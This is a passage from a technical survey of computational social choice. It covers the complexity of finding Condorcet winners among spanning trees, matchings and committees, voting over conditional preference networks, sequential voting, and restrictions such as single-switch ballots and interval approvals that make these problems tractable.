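Testing whether a given spanning tree is a strong Condorcet winner is hard. In Darmann's reduction, the tested tree is a strong Condorcet winner exactly when a 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment. Each variable has a vertex, which a spanning tree can attach to the rest of the graph by a neutral edge, an edge that stands for "true", an edge that stands for "false", or spare edges. A fixed backbone connects everything else. The tested tree consists of the backbone and all the neutral edges. There are four groups of voters, and with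 one exception they all want the whole backbone.

| Voters | Number | Other edges on their ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal voters | m + 2n² + n | every neutral edge |
| Clause voters | one for each clause | the edges for the clause's three literals, and a spare edge for each other variable |
| Variable voters | 2n + 1 for each variable | both the "true" and the "false" edge of that variable, in place of one backbone edge, and a spare edge for each other variable |
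| Backbone voters | 4n + 1 | a spare edge for each variable |

No two voters want the same spare edge. Backbone edges have the most support, neutral edges come next, and the rest have far less support, so T is the only maximum tree and the only possible winner.

A rival to T can replace the neutral edges with the "true" or "false" edges of an assignment. The loyal voters vote against it. Every variable voter gains an edge, each clause voter gains if the assignment satisfies the clause, and the backbone voters are indifferent. With ten variables and 13 clauses there are 487 voters, of whom 223 are loyal. A satisfying assignment has the support of all 210 variable voters and all 13 clause voters, so it ties with T. If the assignment fails a clause, T wins by at least one vote. Rivals that drop backbone edges or rely on spare edges do no better, because the backbone voters and the large groups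 of variable voters withhold too many votes. With one fewer loyal voter, a satisfying assignment beats T, which gives the proof for weak winners.

Darmann's earlier paper, *Popular spanning trees*, showed that testing is coNP-complete even when each voter names just two edges, which can be any two. The 2016 result shows that testing is still hard when each ballot is a complete, feasible network, so the difficulty does not depend on voters submitting incomplete ballots.

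The same conclusion also follows from the hardness of slates. Suppose each yes-no issue has its own triangle of houses, and all the triangles meet at one central house. In each triangle, one edge is on every ballot, and the other two stand for "yes" and "no". A spanning tree contains exactly two edges of each triangle. If it contains both the "yes" and the "no" edge, every voter gets one edge in that triangle, and swapping the "no" edge for the common one leaves nobody worse off. So only rival trees with every common edge need considering, and choosing among them amounts to voting on a slate. The five-voter example of Anscombe's paradox gives a graph with seven houses and three triangles. Its only maximum tree is all-yes, which loses to all-no by three votes to two, so there is no Condorcet tree.

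### Why matchings escape the argument

Adding an edge to a matching may displace two others, one at each end, and removing an edge may make room for two. In the path example, {b} is the strong Condorcet winner under overlap utility, although {a, c} has a higher total utility. Swapping b for a single other edge does not reveal this higher total, since b has three supporters and a and c have two each.

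A Condorcet winner among matchings can therefore have less than the maximum total weight, but it always has at least half. Suppose N is a weak Condorcet winner and e is an edge outside it. Adding e to N displaces at most two edges, f and g. A voter who wants e cannot also want f or g, because a ballot is itself a matching. Everyone who wants e therefore prefers the new matching, and only voters who want f or g can prefer N. Since N does not lose this vote, w(e) is at most w(f) + w(g). We sum these inequalities over the edges of a maximum-weight matching. Each edge of N has two endpoints, so it appears at most twice on the right-hand side, and the maximum total is at most twice the total of N.

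The path shows that no better bound is possible. If 51 voters want {b} and 50 want {a, c}, then {b} wins 51 to 50, even though its total is 51 and the total for {a, c} is 100.

Boehmer and Dierking prove that testing whether a given matching is a Condorcet winner is coNP-complete under overlap utility, for both weak and strong winners. They use the padding reduction from weak Pareto optimality. Its loyal voters must strictly prefer the tested matching M to every other matching, so M must be maximal.

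To arrange this, they first prove that testing weak Pareto optimality stays hard when all ballots and outcomes are maximal. They attach new edges to the old graph, so that every ballot can be completed, and add three separate stars. Voters might then gain through the new edges instead of the old graph, so they replace each original voter with |W| + 4 copies, where |W| is the number of vertices in the old graph. The copies agree about the old edges, but no two of them want the same new edge. A matching has at most |W| + 3 edges, so at least one copy gets nothing from the new ones. If that copy is better off, the improvement must come from the old graph.

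Existence takes more care. In the reductions for committees and trees, the tested outcome is the unique maximum, so all others are out of the running from the start. For matchings, the proof has to eliminate them by other means. With |V| original voters, Boehmer and Dierking's construction for weak winners has three steps:

1. Add two separate pairs of adjacent edges, {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}.
2. Add |V| + 1 loyal voters, who all want M together with a₁ and b₁.
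3. Add two more voters, one who wants only a₂ and one who wants only b₂.

Any matching other than the loyal voters' ideal lacks some edge of that ideal. All |V| + 1 loyal voters prefer the matching obtained by adding this edge and removing any edges that conflict with it. The change can make only the |V| original voters worse off if the edge lies in the old graph, and only a single voter worse off if the edge is a₁ or b₁. The new matching therefore beats the old one, so only the loyal voters' ideal can be a Condorcet winner. A rival needs more than |V| + 1 votes to beat this ideal, so all the original voters and both added voters must prefer the rival. Such a rival exists exactly when all the original voters strictly prefer some matching in the old graph to M. With ten original voters, there are 23 voters in total, and a rival that beats the ideal wins by 12 votes to 11.

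For strong winners, ten loyal voters are enough in the same case, and no extra edges are needed. Any matching other than M can be changed into one that at least ties with it, so only M can be a strong winner. M fails to be one only if all ten original voters prefer the same other matching, which then ties with M ten to ten.

Both existence problems are thus coNP-hard under overlap utility. The overview tables in Boehmer and Dierking and in their conference version list them as "NP-hard", but the theorem and its proof establish coNP-hardness. The two labels are equivalent if a reduction may call a solver repeatedly and reverse its answers. They differ under the usual definition, which allows one call and no reversal, so the theorem does not settle whether either existence problem for matchings is also NP-hard.

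### How hard is existence at most?

Testing a single maximum-weight outcome is enough for committees and spanning trees, but not for matchings. The problem of deciding whether a strong Condorcet winner exists among matchings still has some structure that an algorithm can use.

If there is no strong winner, a short list of outcomes can prove it. In any collection of outcomes, at least one beats or ties with half or more of the others, because in every pair at least one outcome beats or ties with the other. The list is built by adding such an outcome, removing it and everything it beats or ties with from the collection, and repeating until the collection is empty. The collection at least halves each time. Ten applicants and ten posts allow about 235 million matchings, counting those that leave posts empty, so the list has at most 28 entries. Since there is no strong winner, each entry also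 loses to or ties with some other matching, and adding one such matching per entry gives a list of at most 56. No matching beats all the others on this list, so none is a strong winner.

Short lists of this kind allow a randomised algorithm to decide strong existence with polynomially many NP queries, as in the games with groups mentioned earlier. The argument applies to any structure in which comparing two outcomes is easy. The result is weaker than the single test for committees and trees, but it suggests that strong existence for matchings is easier than the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

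The argument fails for weak winners because ties can leave exponentially many possible winners, as in the election with 210 tied committees. A short list may not be enough to refute them all.

| Under overlap utility | Committees | Spanning trees | Matchings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a given outcome, weak or strong | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does a strong winner exist? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-hard; randomised algorithm with NP questions |
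| Does a weak winner exist? | NP-hard and coNP-hard; in Σ₂ᵖ | coNP-hard; in Σ₂ᵖ | coNP-hard; in Σ₂ᵖ |

The last row has a precedent in the games with groups, where researchers knew only that weak existence was NP-hard and coNP-hard until *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Gilboa, 2024) proved it Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Weak existence may also be Σ₂ᵖ-complete for committees, trees and matchings, but a proof would have to work with much cruder preferences, because voters here only mark which parts they want, while players in those games can assign a separate value to each other person.

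## What changes when a preference on one issue depends on another?

Overlap utility cannot represent a diner whose choice of wine depends on the dish. Suppose a group has to order one shared dinner. Alice's ideal is meat with red wine, but if the dish is fish, she wants white wine. Fish with red wine shares one part with her ideal and fish with white wine shares none, so overlap utility wrongly ranks fish with red wine higher.

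### Preferences with conditions

A *CP-net*, short for conditional preference network, describes such a voter with a graph and some tables. The vertices of the graph are the issues, and an arrow from one issue to another means that the choice on the first affects what the voter wants on the second. Each issue has a table with one row for every combination of choices on the issues that point to it. Alice's graph has an arrow from dish to wine, and her tables are:

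- Dish: meat over fish.
- Wine: red over white with meat, and white over red with fish.

Each row compares only outcomes that are the same on every other issue. An *improving flip* changes one issue to the value that the voter prefers, given the rest of the outcome. The voter prefers Y to X if some chain of improving flips leads from X to Y. Alice's improving flips lead from fish and red to fish and white, then to meat and white, then to meat and red, so her net ranks all four dinners.

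Other nets leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Bob prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, and white to red whatever the dish. His best dinner is meat and white and his worst is fish and red, but no chain connects meat and red with fish and white in either direction, so these two are *incomparable*. To rank them, we would need to know whether Bob cares more about the dish or the wine. Lang, Mengin and Xia, in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*, study voters who also rank the issues by importance, which makes such pairs comparable.

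CP-nets can be very compact. With twenty yes-no issues and at most three arrows into each, a voter fills in at most 160 rows, although there are over a million possible slates. But comparing two outcomes may be hard, because a chain of improvements sometimes has to change an issue and later change it back. Suppose Alice also wants cake with white wine and fruit with red. She can improve a dinner of fish, red wine and fruit by switching to white wine, then to cake, then to meat, and finally back to red wine. She therefore prefers meat, red wine and cake to the dinner she started with. Without the temporary change of wine the chain would fail, since she does not want to swap fruit for cake while the wine is red.

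### Voters who cannot compare

Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, analyse groups in which each of m voters has a CP-net over the same issues. They define two ways for a group to prefer Y to X:

- Y *Pareto dominates* X if every voter prefers Y.
- Y *majority dominates* X if the voters who prefer Y outnumber all the others together, including those who find the two incomparable.

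An outcome is *optimal* if no other outcome dominates it, and *optimum* if it dominates every other outcome. Pareto optimal here means weakly Pareto optimal. A Pareto optimum is much rarer, since every voter must prefer it to every other outcome. Majority optimal and majority optimum outcomes correspond to weak and strong Condorcet winners, respectively, but only when every voter can compare every pair of outcomes.

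This example has four diners, and the preferences of the first three follow the pattern of an example by Lukasiewicz and Malizia. Chuck decides on the wine first and wants meat with red and fish with white. Dana prefers fish to meat whatever the wine, and red to white whatever the main course.

| Diner | Dinners from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Alice | meat-red, meat-white, fish-white, fish-red |
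| Bob | meat-white, then meat-red and fish-white (incomparable), then fish-red |
| Chuck | meat-red, fish-red, fish-white, meat-white |
| Dana | fish-red, then meat-red and fish-white (incomparable), then meat-white |

Among Alice, Bob and Chuck, meat-red is the majority optimum, because at least two of the three prefer it to each other dinner. Once Dana joins, meat-red still beats meat-white and fish-red by three votes to one. Alice and Chuck prefer it to fish-white, while Bob and Dana cannot compare the two. If we leave Bob and Dana out of this comparison, as earlier sections did with indifferent voters, meat-red wins two to none and is a strong Condorcet winner. Under Lukasiewicz and Malizia's definition, two out of four is not a majority, so there is no majority optimum. Fish-white is even majority optimal, because it ties two to two with meat-white and fish-red.

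The stricter count makes sense if incomparability means missing information. When a net leaves two outcomes incomparable, some full rankings that agree with the net rank one above the other, and some rank them the opposite way. Bob may prefer fish-white to meat-red even though his net doesn't show it. Under this count, Y therefore majority dominates X exactly when Y would win the vote against X whatever the voters' missing preferences are. If Bob and Dana really have no preference, it is more reasonable to leave them out of the count.

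### What each question costs

The earlier upper bounds assumed that comparing two outcomes is easy, which is no longer true. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove the following results, where the numbers in brackets show how many voters are enough to make the problem hard.

| Question | Pareto voting | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does Y dominate X? | NP-complete (1) | NP-complete (1) |
| Is X optimal? | coNP-complete (2) | coNP-complete (2) |
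| Is there an optimal outcome? | always | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (6) |
| Is X the optimum? | logarithmic memory | Π₂ᵖ-complete (3) |
| Is there an optimum? | polynomial time | Π₂ᵖ-hard and in D₂ᵖ (3) |

Π₂ᵖ contains the problems whose complements, formed by swapping the "yes" and "no" answers, are in Σ₂ᵖ. A problem is in D₂ᵖ if its answer is "yes" exactly when the answers to one Σ₂ᵖ question and one Π₂ᵖ question are both "yes".

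All these results concern nets that are *acyclic* (no issue depends on itself, directly or through other issues), *binary* (each issue has two options) and *polynomially connected* (the number of paths between any two issues is at most polynomial in the size of the net). The hardness results hold even if no issue depends on more than three others. Dominance is in NP for these nets because they are polynomially connected. Nobody knows whether it is in NP for all acyclic binary nets, but Allen conjectured that the shortest chains have at most on the order of n² flips for n issues, which would imply that it is. For nets with cycles, dominance is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

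A Pareto optimal outcome always exists, because every acyclic net has a single best outcome and we can still choose one voter's best outcome, as before. We can find this outcome by going through the issues in the order of the arrows and taking the voter's preferred value for each, given the values already chosen.

The optimum is also easy to test, because every voter must prefer it to everything else. It therefore exists only if all voters have the same favourite. To test X, a computer checks whether any voter has an improving flip from X. Malizia (2018) proves in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* that deciding whether the favourites coincide is P-complete, so running many processors in parallel probably does not speed it up much.

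**Majority voting.** Here even an optimal outcome may not exist. Lukasiewicz and Malizia construct four voters over two issues, which we can restate as dinners:

- Alice: meat-red, meat-white, fish-white, fish-red
- voter 2: meat-white, fish-white, fish-red, meat-red
- voter 3: fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white
- voter 4: fish-red, meat-red, meat-white, fish-white

Each dinner in Alice's list beats the next by three votes to one, and her last choice, fish-red, beats her first by the same margin.

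To refute the claim that X is the majority optimum, we can name a rival Y that X does not dominate. With CP-nets, proving this means ruling out every chain for enough voters that X lacks a majority, and no short proof of that is known. The test is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than under overlap utility, where naming Y was enough and the test was in coNP.

An optimum exists exactly when at least one outcome is majority optimal and every majority optimal outcome is an optimum. Checking the first condition is in Σ₂ᵖ and checking the second is in Π₂ᵖ, so deciding whether an optimum exists is in D₂ᵖ. Lukasiewicz and Malizia leave open whether the problem is D₂ᵖ-complete.

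The difficulty changes with the way votes are counted. In *max voting*, Y dominates X if the voters who prefer Y outnumber those who prefer X and also outnumber those who find the two incomparable. Malizia proves that deciding whether an optimal outcome exists is then Σ₃ᵖ-complete, another level up the polynomial hierarchy. Showing that Y dominates X requires showing both that certain voters prefer Y and that the remaining voters don't, but a short proof can show only the first. The same obstacle arises when the count leaves out voters who cannot compare the two outcomes.

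*Rank voting* scores an outcome by adding up, over all voters, the smallest number of improving flips needed to get from it to the voter's favourite. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022) show that all the rank voting tasks they study can be solved in polynomial time. In an acyclic binary net, the number of flips equals the number of issues on which the outcome differs from the favourite, so rank voting ranks outcomes the same way as overlap utility. For example, fish-red is one flip from Alice's favourite and fish-white is two flips away, although she prefers fish-white.

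### Why two voters are enough for hardness

The proof for Pareto optimality begins with a single voter whose preferences imitate a 3-SAT formula. Think of every issue as a switch that is on or off:

- Each variable has a "true" switch and a "false" switch. The voter always prefers both to be on.
- Each literal in each clause has a switch. The voter wants it on while the matching variable switch is on and the opposite one is off, and wants it off at all other times.
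- Each clause has a switch. The voter wants it on if at least one of its three literal switches is on, and off otherwise.

X has every switch off. Y has all variable and clause switches on and all literal switches off.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, a chain leads from X to Y. It turns on the variable switches that match the assignment, then the switches of the true literals, then every clause switch, and then the remaining variable switches. The voter now wants the literal switches off again, and turning them off gives Y.

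Conversely, suppose there is a chain from X to Y. The voter never turns a variable switch off, so whichever of a variable's two switches comes on first fixes its value for the whole chain. Literal switches can come on only if they agree with these values. Every clause switch is on at the end, so at least one literal in each clause was true at some point. The values therefore satisfy the formula. Since a chain exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, deciding whether the voter prefers Y to X is NP-hard.

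For Pareto optimality, Lukasiewicz and Malizia use two copies of these switches and two voters. Voter 1 can run the first copy freely. A set of linking switches comes on fully only when every clause switch in the first copy is on. Until then, voter 1 wants the second copy to stay off. Voter 2 has the same preferences with the copies swapped.

At the starting point, everything is off. If the formula is satisfiable, voter 1 can work through the first copy, the links and then the second copy, while voter 2 goes through them in the reverse order. Both reach the same outcome, so both prefer it to the starting point. If the formula is not satisfiable, neither voter can get to the other copy. Every outcome voter 1 prefers to the starting point then changes the first copy, and every outcome voter 2 prefers leaves it unchanged, so no outcome is better for both. The starting point is therefore Pareto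 optimal exactly when the formula has no solution.

With two voters, a majority is both of them, so the same proof covers majority optimality. The Σ₂ᵖ result needs six voters and a formula whose variables fall into two groups. An outcome avoids defeat by a majority exactly when it encodes values for the first group and no values for the second group complete them to a solution of the formula.

### Deciding one issue at a time

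Voters can avoid comparing whole outcomes by voting on the issues separately, but conditional preferences can make the result terrible. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, give an example in which a town decides whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court:

| Voters | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | pool only, court only, neither, both |
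| 3 and 4 | court only, pool only, neither, both |
| 5 | both, pool only, court only, neither |

If everyone votes for the parts of their favourite outcome, the pool and the court each pass by three votes to two. The town then builds both, the worst outcome for four of the five voters.

In *sequential voting*, the town announces each result before the next vote. If the pool comes first, it passes, and the court then fails by four votes to one. The town builds only the pool, which is the strong Condorcet winner. If the court comes first, by the same reasoning the town builds only the court, an outcome that loses to the pool alone by three votes to two. The person who sets the order therefore decides the outcome. Voters 1 to 4 also have to guess during the first vote, because their preference depends on the result of the second.

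Optimistic guesses can lead to bad outcomes. In a 101-voter version of another example by Lang and Xia, there are three proposals. Fifty voters want only A and B to pass, fifty want only A and C, and one wants only B and C. For some rankings of the other outcomes, voting on A, then B, then C can pass all three, although every voter would prefer any of the four outcomes in which A fails.

Lang and Xia remove the guessing by assuming that the issues can be ordered so that every voter's preference on each issue depends only on earlier ones. Alice and the third voter in the majority cycle fit the order dish, then wine. The second and fourth choose the dish to suit the wine, so the four have no common order. When a common order exists, voters know what they want on each issue when it comes to a vote, and each answers only one question per issue.

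Sequential majority voting then elects the strong Condorcet winner if there is one. Let W be that winner, and compare it with the outcome that differs from it only on issue j. Preferences on issue j depend only on earlier issues, so this comparison is the same as the group's vote on issue j when the earlier issues have W's values. W wins the comparison for every j, so the group chooses W's value on each issue in turn.

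Sequential voting does not show whether its result is a Condorcet winner. Independent issues can be voted on in any order, so the method can be used in the five-voter example of Anscombe's paradox, where it elects all-yes even though a majority prefers all-no. In Kadane's tax example, it passes all three measures even though every voter would rather reject them all. Lang and Xia list Pareto efficiency and neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat all outcomes alike, among the properties that a sequence of votes can lose even if each single vote has them.

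The assumption of a common order is also demanding. The first four voters in the town do not fit any acyclic net, because their preference on the pool depends on the court and vice versa. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, prove that with p yes-no issues, at most a fraction p!/2^(2^(p−2)) of all rankings fit an acyclic net. This bound is about 1% for six issues and less than one in 10⁷⁰ for ten. Real preferences are not random rankings, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but a single voter with a different order breaks the assumption. A group can vote jointly on issues that depend on each other, as the town could by choosing among four options for the pool and the court, but the joint vote may be as large as the original problem.

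### Winning against the neighbours

Xia and colleagues drop the common order and compare only neighbours, which are outcomes that differ on one issue. A *local Condorcet winner* beats each of its neighbours in a majority vote. A CP-net always ranks neighbours, even if it has cycles, so every voter can vote in each comparison. Testing an outcome is quick, taking 2,000 look-ups in the voters' tables for twenty issues and 100 voters.

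Every strong Condorcet winner is a local one, but a local winner may lose to an outcome that differs on several issues. In the town, "pool only" and "court only" are both local winners because each beats "both" by four votes to one and "neither" unanimously, but "court only" loses to "pool only". A local winner need not even be weakly Pareto optimal. Passing all three measures in the tax example is not, although it beats every neighbour by two votes to one. With a common order and an odd number of voters, sequential majority voting selects the only local winner.

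Without a common order there may be no local winner, as in the cycle of four dinners. Conitzer, Lang and Xia prove in *Hypercubewise Preference Aggregation in Multi-Issue Domains* that if voters' nets are uniformly random, the expected number of local winners is 1 and at least one exists with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With p issues and an odd number of voters, an outcome beats each of its p neighbours independently with probability ½, so it is a local winner with probability 1/2ᵖ. There are 2ᵖ outcomes, so the expected number of local winners is 1. Deciding whether a particular group has a local winner is NP-complete.

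Xia and colleagues propose a rule for groups without one. They draw an arrow between every two neighbours based on which one the majority prefers, then apply a standard method for choosing winners from the resulting graph. One such method, the Schwartz set, would select all four dinners in the cycle, so the group would still need a tie-break.

Local winners can also serve as a shortlist, because a group that wants a true Condorcet winner only has to test them. Li and Vo, in *Choosing Combinatorial Social Choice by Heuristic Search*, instead build outcomes one issue at a time. For each partial outcome, they work out the best result each voter could still get, then extend the most promising partial outcome. If voters have numerical scores and the group minimises, say, the worst voter's penalty, the search is guaranteed to find a best outcome. For rules designed to elect Condorcet winners, the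 search is only approximate, because a partial outcome that looks poor may still lead to the winner.

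## Which restrictions make these problems tractable?

Conditional preferences make most of these problems even harder, but restrictions can make them tractable. Efficient algorithms exist when voters' opinions follow a pattern, when the group rules out some wasteful outcomes, or when there are only a few voters.

### Opinions that switch once

A set of ballots on yes-no issues is *single-switch* if we can reverse the wording of some issues and then reorder the issues so that every voter's yes votes come either all at the start of the list or all at the end. Reversing an issue is harmless, since a yes to building the pool is a no to leaving it unbuilt. Here are five voters and four issues:

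| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

There is no obvious pattern, but if we reverse issues 2 and 4 and change the order, one appears:

| Voter | Issue 4, reversed | Issue 2, reversed | Issue 1 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
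| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes |

Laffond and Lainé introduced the condition in 2006 and proved that it rules out Ostrogorski's paradox when all issues count equally. Baharav and colleagues extend this to the case where all voters share the same issue weights, showing that every issue-wise majority is then a weak Condorcet winner.

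To see why, take the reordered list of t issues and an issue-wise majority p, and compare p with its opposite. Let bᵢ be the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes on issue i. For a voter who says yes to exactly the first i issues, let Aᵢ be the total weight of the issues on which the voter agrees with p, minus the total weight of those on which the voter disagrees. This voter prefers p if Aᵢ is positive, and a voter with the opposite ballot prefers p if Aᵢ is negative.

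1. Let xᵢ be the number of voters who say yes to exactly the first i issues, minus the number with the opposite ballot. Then p leads its opposite by the sum of xᵢ · sgn(Aᵢ), where sgn is 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign.
2. Between issue i and issue i + 1, only the voters counted in xᵢ change their answer, so bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁ = 2xᵢ. This also holds for the last issue if we treat issue 1, reversed, as issue t + 1.
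3. Substituting this and regrouping, twice the lead is the sum of bᵢ · (sgn(Aᵢ) − sgn(Aᵢ₋₁)), where A₀ = −Aₜ.
4. Going from Aᵢ₋₁ to Aᵢ adds twice the weight of issue i if p says yes to it, and subtracts the same amount if p says no. The bracket is therefore never negative in the first case and never positive in the second. Since p follows the majority, bᵢ has the matching sign or is 0. No term is negative, so p does not lose.

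For any other rival, only the issues on which it differs from p matter. Dropping the rest leaves the ballots single-switch, and the rival is the opposite of p on the remaining issues, so the same argument applies. With an odd number of voters, bᵢ is never 0. The sign of Aᵢ must change somewhere, because A₀ = −Aₜ and consecutive values of Aᵢ differ. The lead is then strictly positive, so the issue-wise majority is a strong Condorcet winner. In the example, this winner is no on issue 1 and yes on the others.

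The guarantee fails under personal weights. The earlier example is a counterexample because any ballots on two issues are single-switch. In that example, yes-yes was the issue-wise majority by weight but lost to no-yes by three votes to two.

A group can check the condition in time proportional to the size of the table of votes. The algorithm of Baharav and colleagues has four steps:

1. Reverse every issue on which voter 1 says yes.
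2. Take any column and find the column that differs from it for the most voters.
3. Sort all columns by the number of voters for whom they differ from the column found in step 2.
4. Check whether each voter's yes votes now come all at the start or all at the end.

Step 1 is safe because if a valid list exists, there is also one in which voter 1 says no throughout. Moving the first issue of a valid list to the end and reversing it gives another valid list, and repeating this eventually produces the one we need. In a valid list each voter changes their answer at most once, so columns that are further apart differ for at least as many voters. The column that differs from a given column for the most voters is therefore an end of the list, and sorting the columns by the number of voters for whom they differ from that end recovers the order. In the example, issue 1 differs from reversed issue 4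 for two voters and from each of the other columns for one, so reversed issue 4 is an end. The other three columns differ from it for one, two and three voters.

If the check fails, a small piece of the table proves that no valid list exists. It is one of two patterns:

- Three voters and four issues. Voters 2 and 3 both agree with voter 1 on one issue, only voter 2 does on another, only voter 3 does on another, and neither does on the last.
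- Four voters and three issues. Compared with voter 1, each of the other voters has one issue that stands out, either as the only agreement or as the only disagreement, and it is a different issue for each of them.

The five-voter example of Anscombe's paradox contains the second pattern, since voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with voter 4 on a single issue, which is different for each of them. To find a pattern quickly, the algorithm splits the voters into five groups. A pattern involves at most four voters, so at least one group contains none of them and can be removed. The algorithm discards that group, repeats until only a few voters are left, and then does the same with the issues.

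Single-switch ballots are rare unless opinions really have this structure, because it is easy to produce the first pattern. Three voters who answer twenty issues at random avoid it with a probability of only about 1.3%. But Laffond and Lainé also proved that no wider condition of this kind can work, because whenever ballots are not single-switch, adding copies of some of them or of their opposites can make an issue-wise majority lose.

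### Large majorities

Another condition can be checked from the vote totals alone. Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three fourths. Baharav and colleagues extend this result to weighted issues, whether voters share the same weights or each have their own.

The proof uses the fact that the average majority equals the average share of the issues, by weight, on which a voter agrees with the issue-wise majority. Suppose the issue-wise majority loses to its opposite, with s supporters among n voters. By weight, each supporter agrees with it on at most all the issues, each abstainer on exactly half, and each opponent on less than half. These shares therefore sum to less than s + (n − s)/2 = n/2 + s/2. Since opponents outnumber supporters, s is less than n/2, so the sum is below 3n/4 and the average majority is below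 3/4.

The threshold is almost exact. Suppose 50 voters say yes to all of 101 issues, and 51 voters each say yes to 50 of them, with those yes votes spread evenly across the issues. Every issue then passes with at least 75 of the 101 votes, but the 51 voters, a majority, all prefer rejecting every issue to passing them all.

Ostrogorski's paradox can occur even when the majorities average three fourths, because a rival proposal may differ from the issue-wise majority on the closest issues alone. If we add two unanimous issues to the five-voter example, the average majority rises to 76%, but all-yes still loses to the proposal with no on the original three issues. To exclude the paradox, Baharav and colleagues require a majority of at least three fourths on every issue, under shared weights. The issue-wise majority is then a weak Condorcet winner, and anyone can confirm this from the published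 results without seeing a ballot.

### Committees when approvals form intervals

For committees under overlap utility, the earlier test applies when each voter approves at most two candidates. Schünke instead restricts the pattern of approvals in one of two ways. With *candidate intervals*, the candidates can be ordered so that every voter approves a consecutive block, as when voters approve neighbouring parties on a left–right scale. With *voter intervals*, the voters can be ordered so that every candidate's supporters are consecutive.

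Candidate d dominates candidate c if everyone who approves c also approves d, and at least one other voter approves d. Schünke proves that with either kind of interval, a committee is strongly Pareto optimal exactly when no outsider dominates a member. Checking a ten-member committee chosen from 100 candidates therefore requires comparing only 900 pairs of candidates.

If an outsider dominates a member, swapping the two is an improvement. The converse takes more work. For voter intervals, suppose no outsider dominates a member, but some rival committee dominates the current one. Once the members they share are set aside, there are as many newcomers as departing members. Every voter approves at least as many newcomers as departing members, and at least one voter approves more.

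1. Let i be the last voter in the order who approves any departing member, let c be such a member, and let d be a newcomer whom i approves.
2. If d's supporters start no later than c's, they include all of c's. Since d does not dominate c, the two have the same supporters, and removing both changes no comparison.
3. If d's supporters start later than c's, we also remove both. Every voter up to i who loses d loses c as well, and the voters after i approve no departing member, so nobody ends up with more departing members than newcomers. The first supporter of c loses a departing member but no newcomer, so this voter now approves strictly more newcomers.

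Either way, the smaller sets still satisfy the assumptions, so we can repeat the steps. (If nobody approves any remaining departing member, a newcomer with a supporter dominates a departing member, which we ruled out.) Eventually both sets are empty, so nobody can approve more newcomers than departing members, which is a contradiction. With candidate intervals, Schünke shows that each departing member needs newcomers on both sides in the order, so the newcomers would have to outnumber the departing members.

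Candidate intervals also make the lottery test for Pareto optimality exact. Each constraint in the test's linear program sums a consecutive block of variables, so the program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. A lottery can therefore dominate a committee only if another committee does.

With intervals, adding the most approved outsider to a Pareto optimal committee also gives a larger Pareto optimal committee. A group can turn any Pareto optimal committee into any other of the same size by single swaps, using only candidates from the two committees and staying Pareto optimal throughout. Without intervals this can fail, and Schünke gives two Pareto optimal committees of two that are more than two swaps apart if every committee along the way must be Pareto optimal.

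The most useful consequence of intervals is a fast rule that guarantees both justified representation and Pareto optimality. Dong's theorem rules out such a rule for approval ballots in general. The rule for intervals even guarantees EJR+, a stronger fairness condition than justified representation. With n voters and k seats, EJR+ requires that, for every whole number ℓ, whenever at least ℓ · n/k voters approve the same unelected candidate, at least one of them approves ℓ or more elected members.

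Schünke adapts a greedy algorithm by Markus Brill and Dominik Peters. The adapted version runs one round for each ℓ = k, k − 1, …, 1. In each round, an unelected candidate qualifies if at least ℓ · n/k of its supporters each approve fewer than ℓ of the members elected so far. The algorithm repeatedly elects the qualifying candidate with the most approvals overall until none qualifies. Any seats left go to the most approved remaining candidates. Brill and Peters had shown that the order within each round does not affect fairness, and choosing the most approved candidate adds Pareto optimality. If d dominates c, then d has more approvals and qualifies whenever c does, so the algorithm never elects c without d.

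### When only maximal matchings count

Requiring every ballot and every outcome to be a maximal matching is a natural restriction, since a firm with eligible applicants for its empty posts would normally fill them. Boehmer and Dierking find that this restriction makes the problems for matchings easier under κ-missing approval, because a voter then approves relatively few matchings.

Suppose voter v approves a maximal matching M that lacks j ≤ κ edges of v's ballot. The ballot is also a maximal matching, so every edge of M outside the ballot shares an endpoint with a ballot edge. That ballot edge must be one of the j missing from M, because no two edges of M share an endpoint. The missing edges have 2j endpoints, and M has at most one edge at each, so M contains at most 2j edges from outside the ballot. If the graph has |E| edges, there are at most |E|ʲ ways to choose the missing edges and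 on the order of |E|²ʲ ways to choose the new ones. For fixed κ, each voter therefore approves at most on the order of |E|^(3κ) matchings, and |V| voters together approve at most on the order of |V| · |E|^(3κ).

An algorithm can list all of these and count their approvals, which settles every question in the table below. The true number can be much smaller than the bound. For example, if ten applicants are all eligible for ten posts, every maximal matching fills every post. For κ = 0 or 1, a board member approves only their own ballot, because a matching that keeps all but one of its edges leaves one applicant and one post, which can only be matched to each other. For κ = 2, the member also approves the 45 matchings that swap two applicants. Twenty board members therefore approve at most 920 of the 3,628,800 matchings, while the general bound is about 20 trillion. The exponent in the bound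 grows with κ, so the method suits only small κ.

Without the restriction to maximal matchings, a voter who lists a single edge approves every matching that contains it, and there may be exponentially many.

| Task, with maximal matchings only | Overlap utility | One-edge approval | κ-missing approval, κ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
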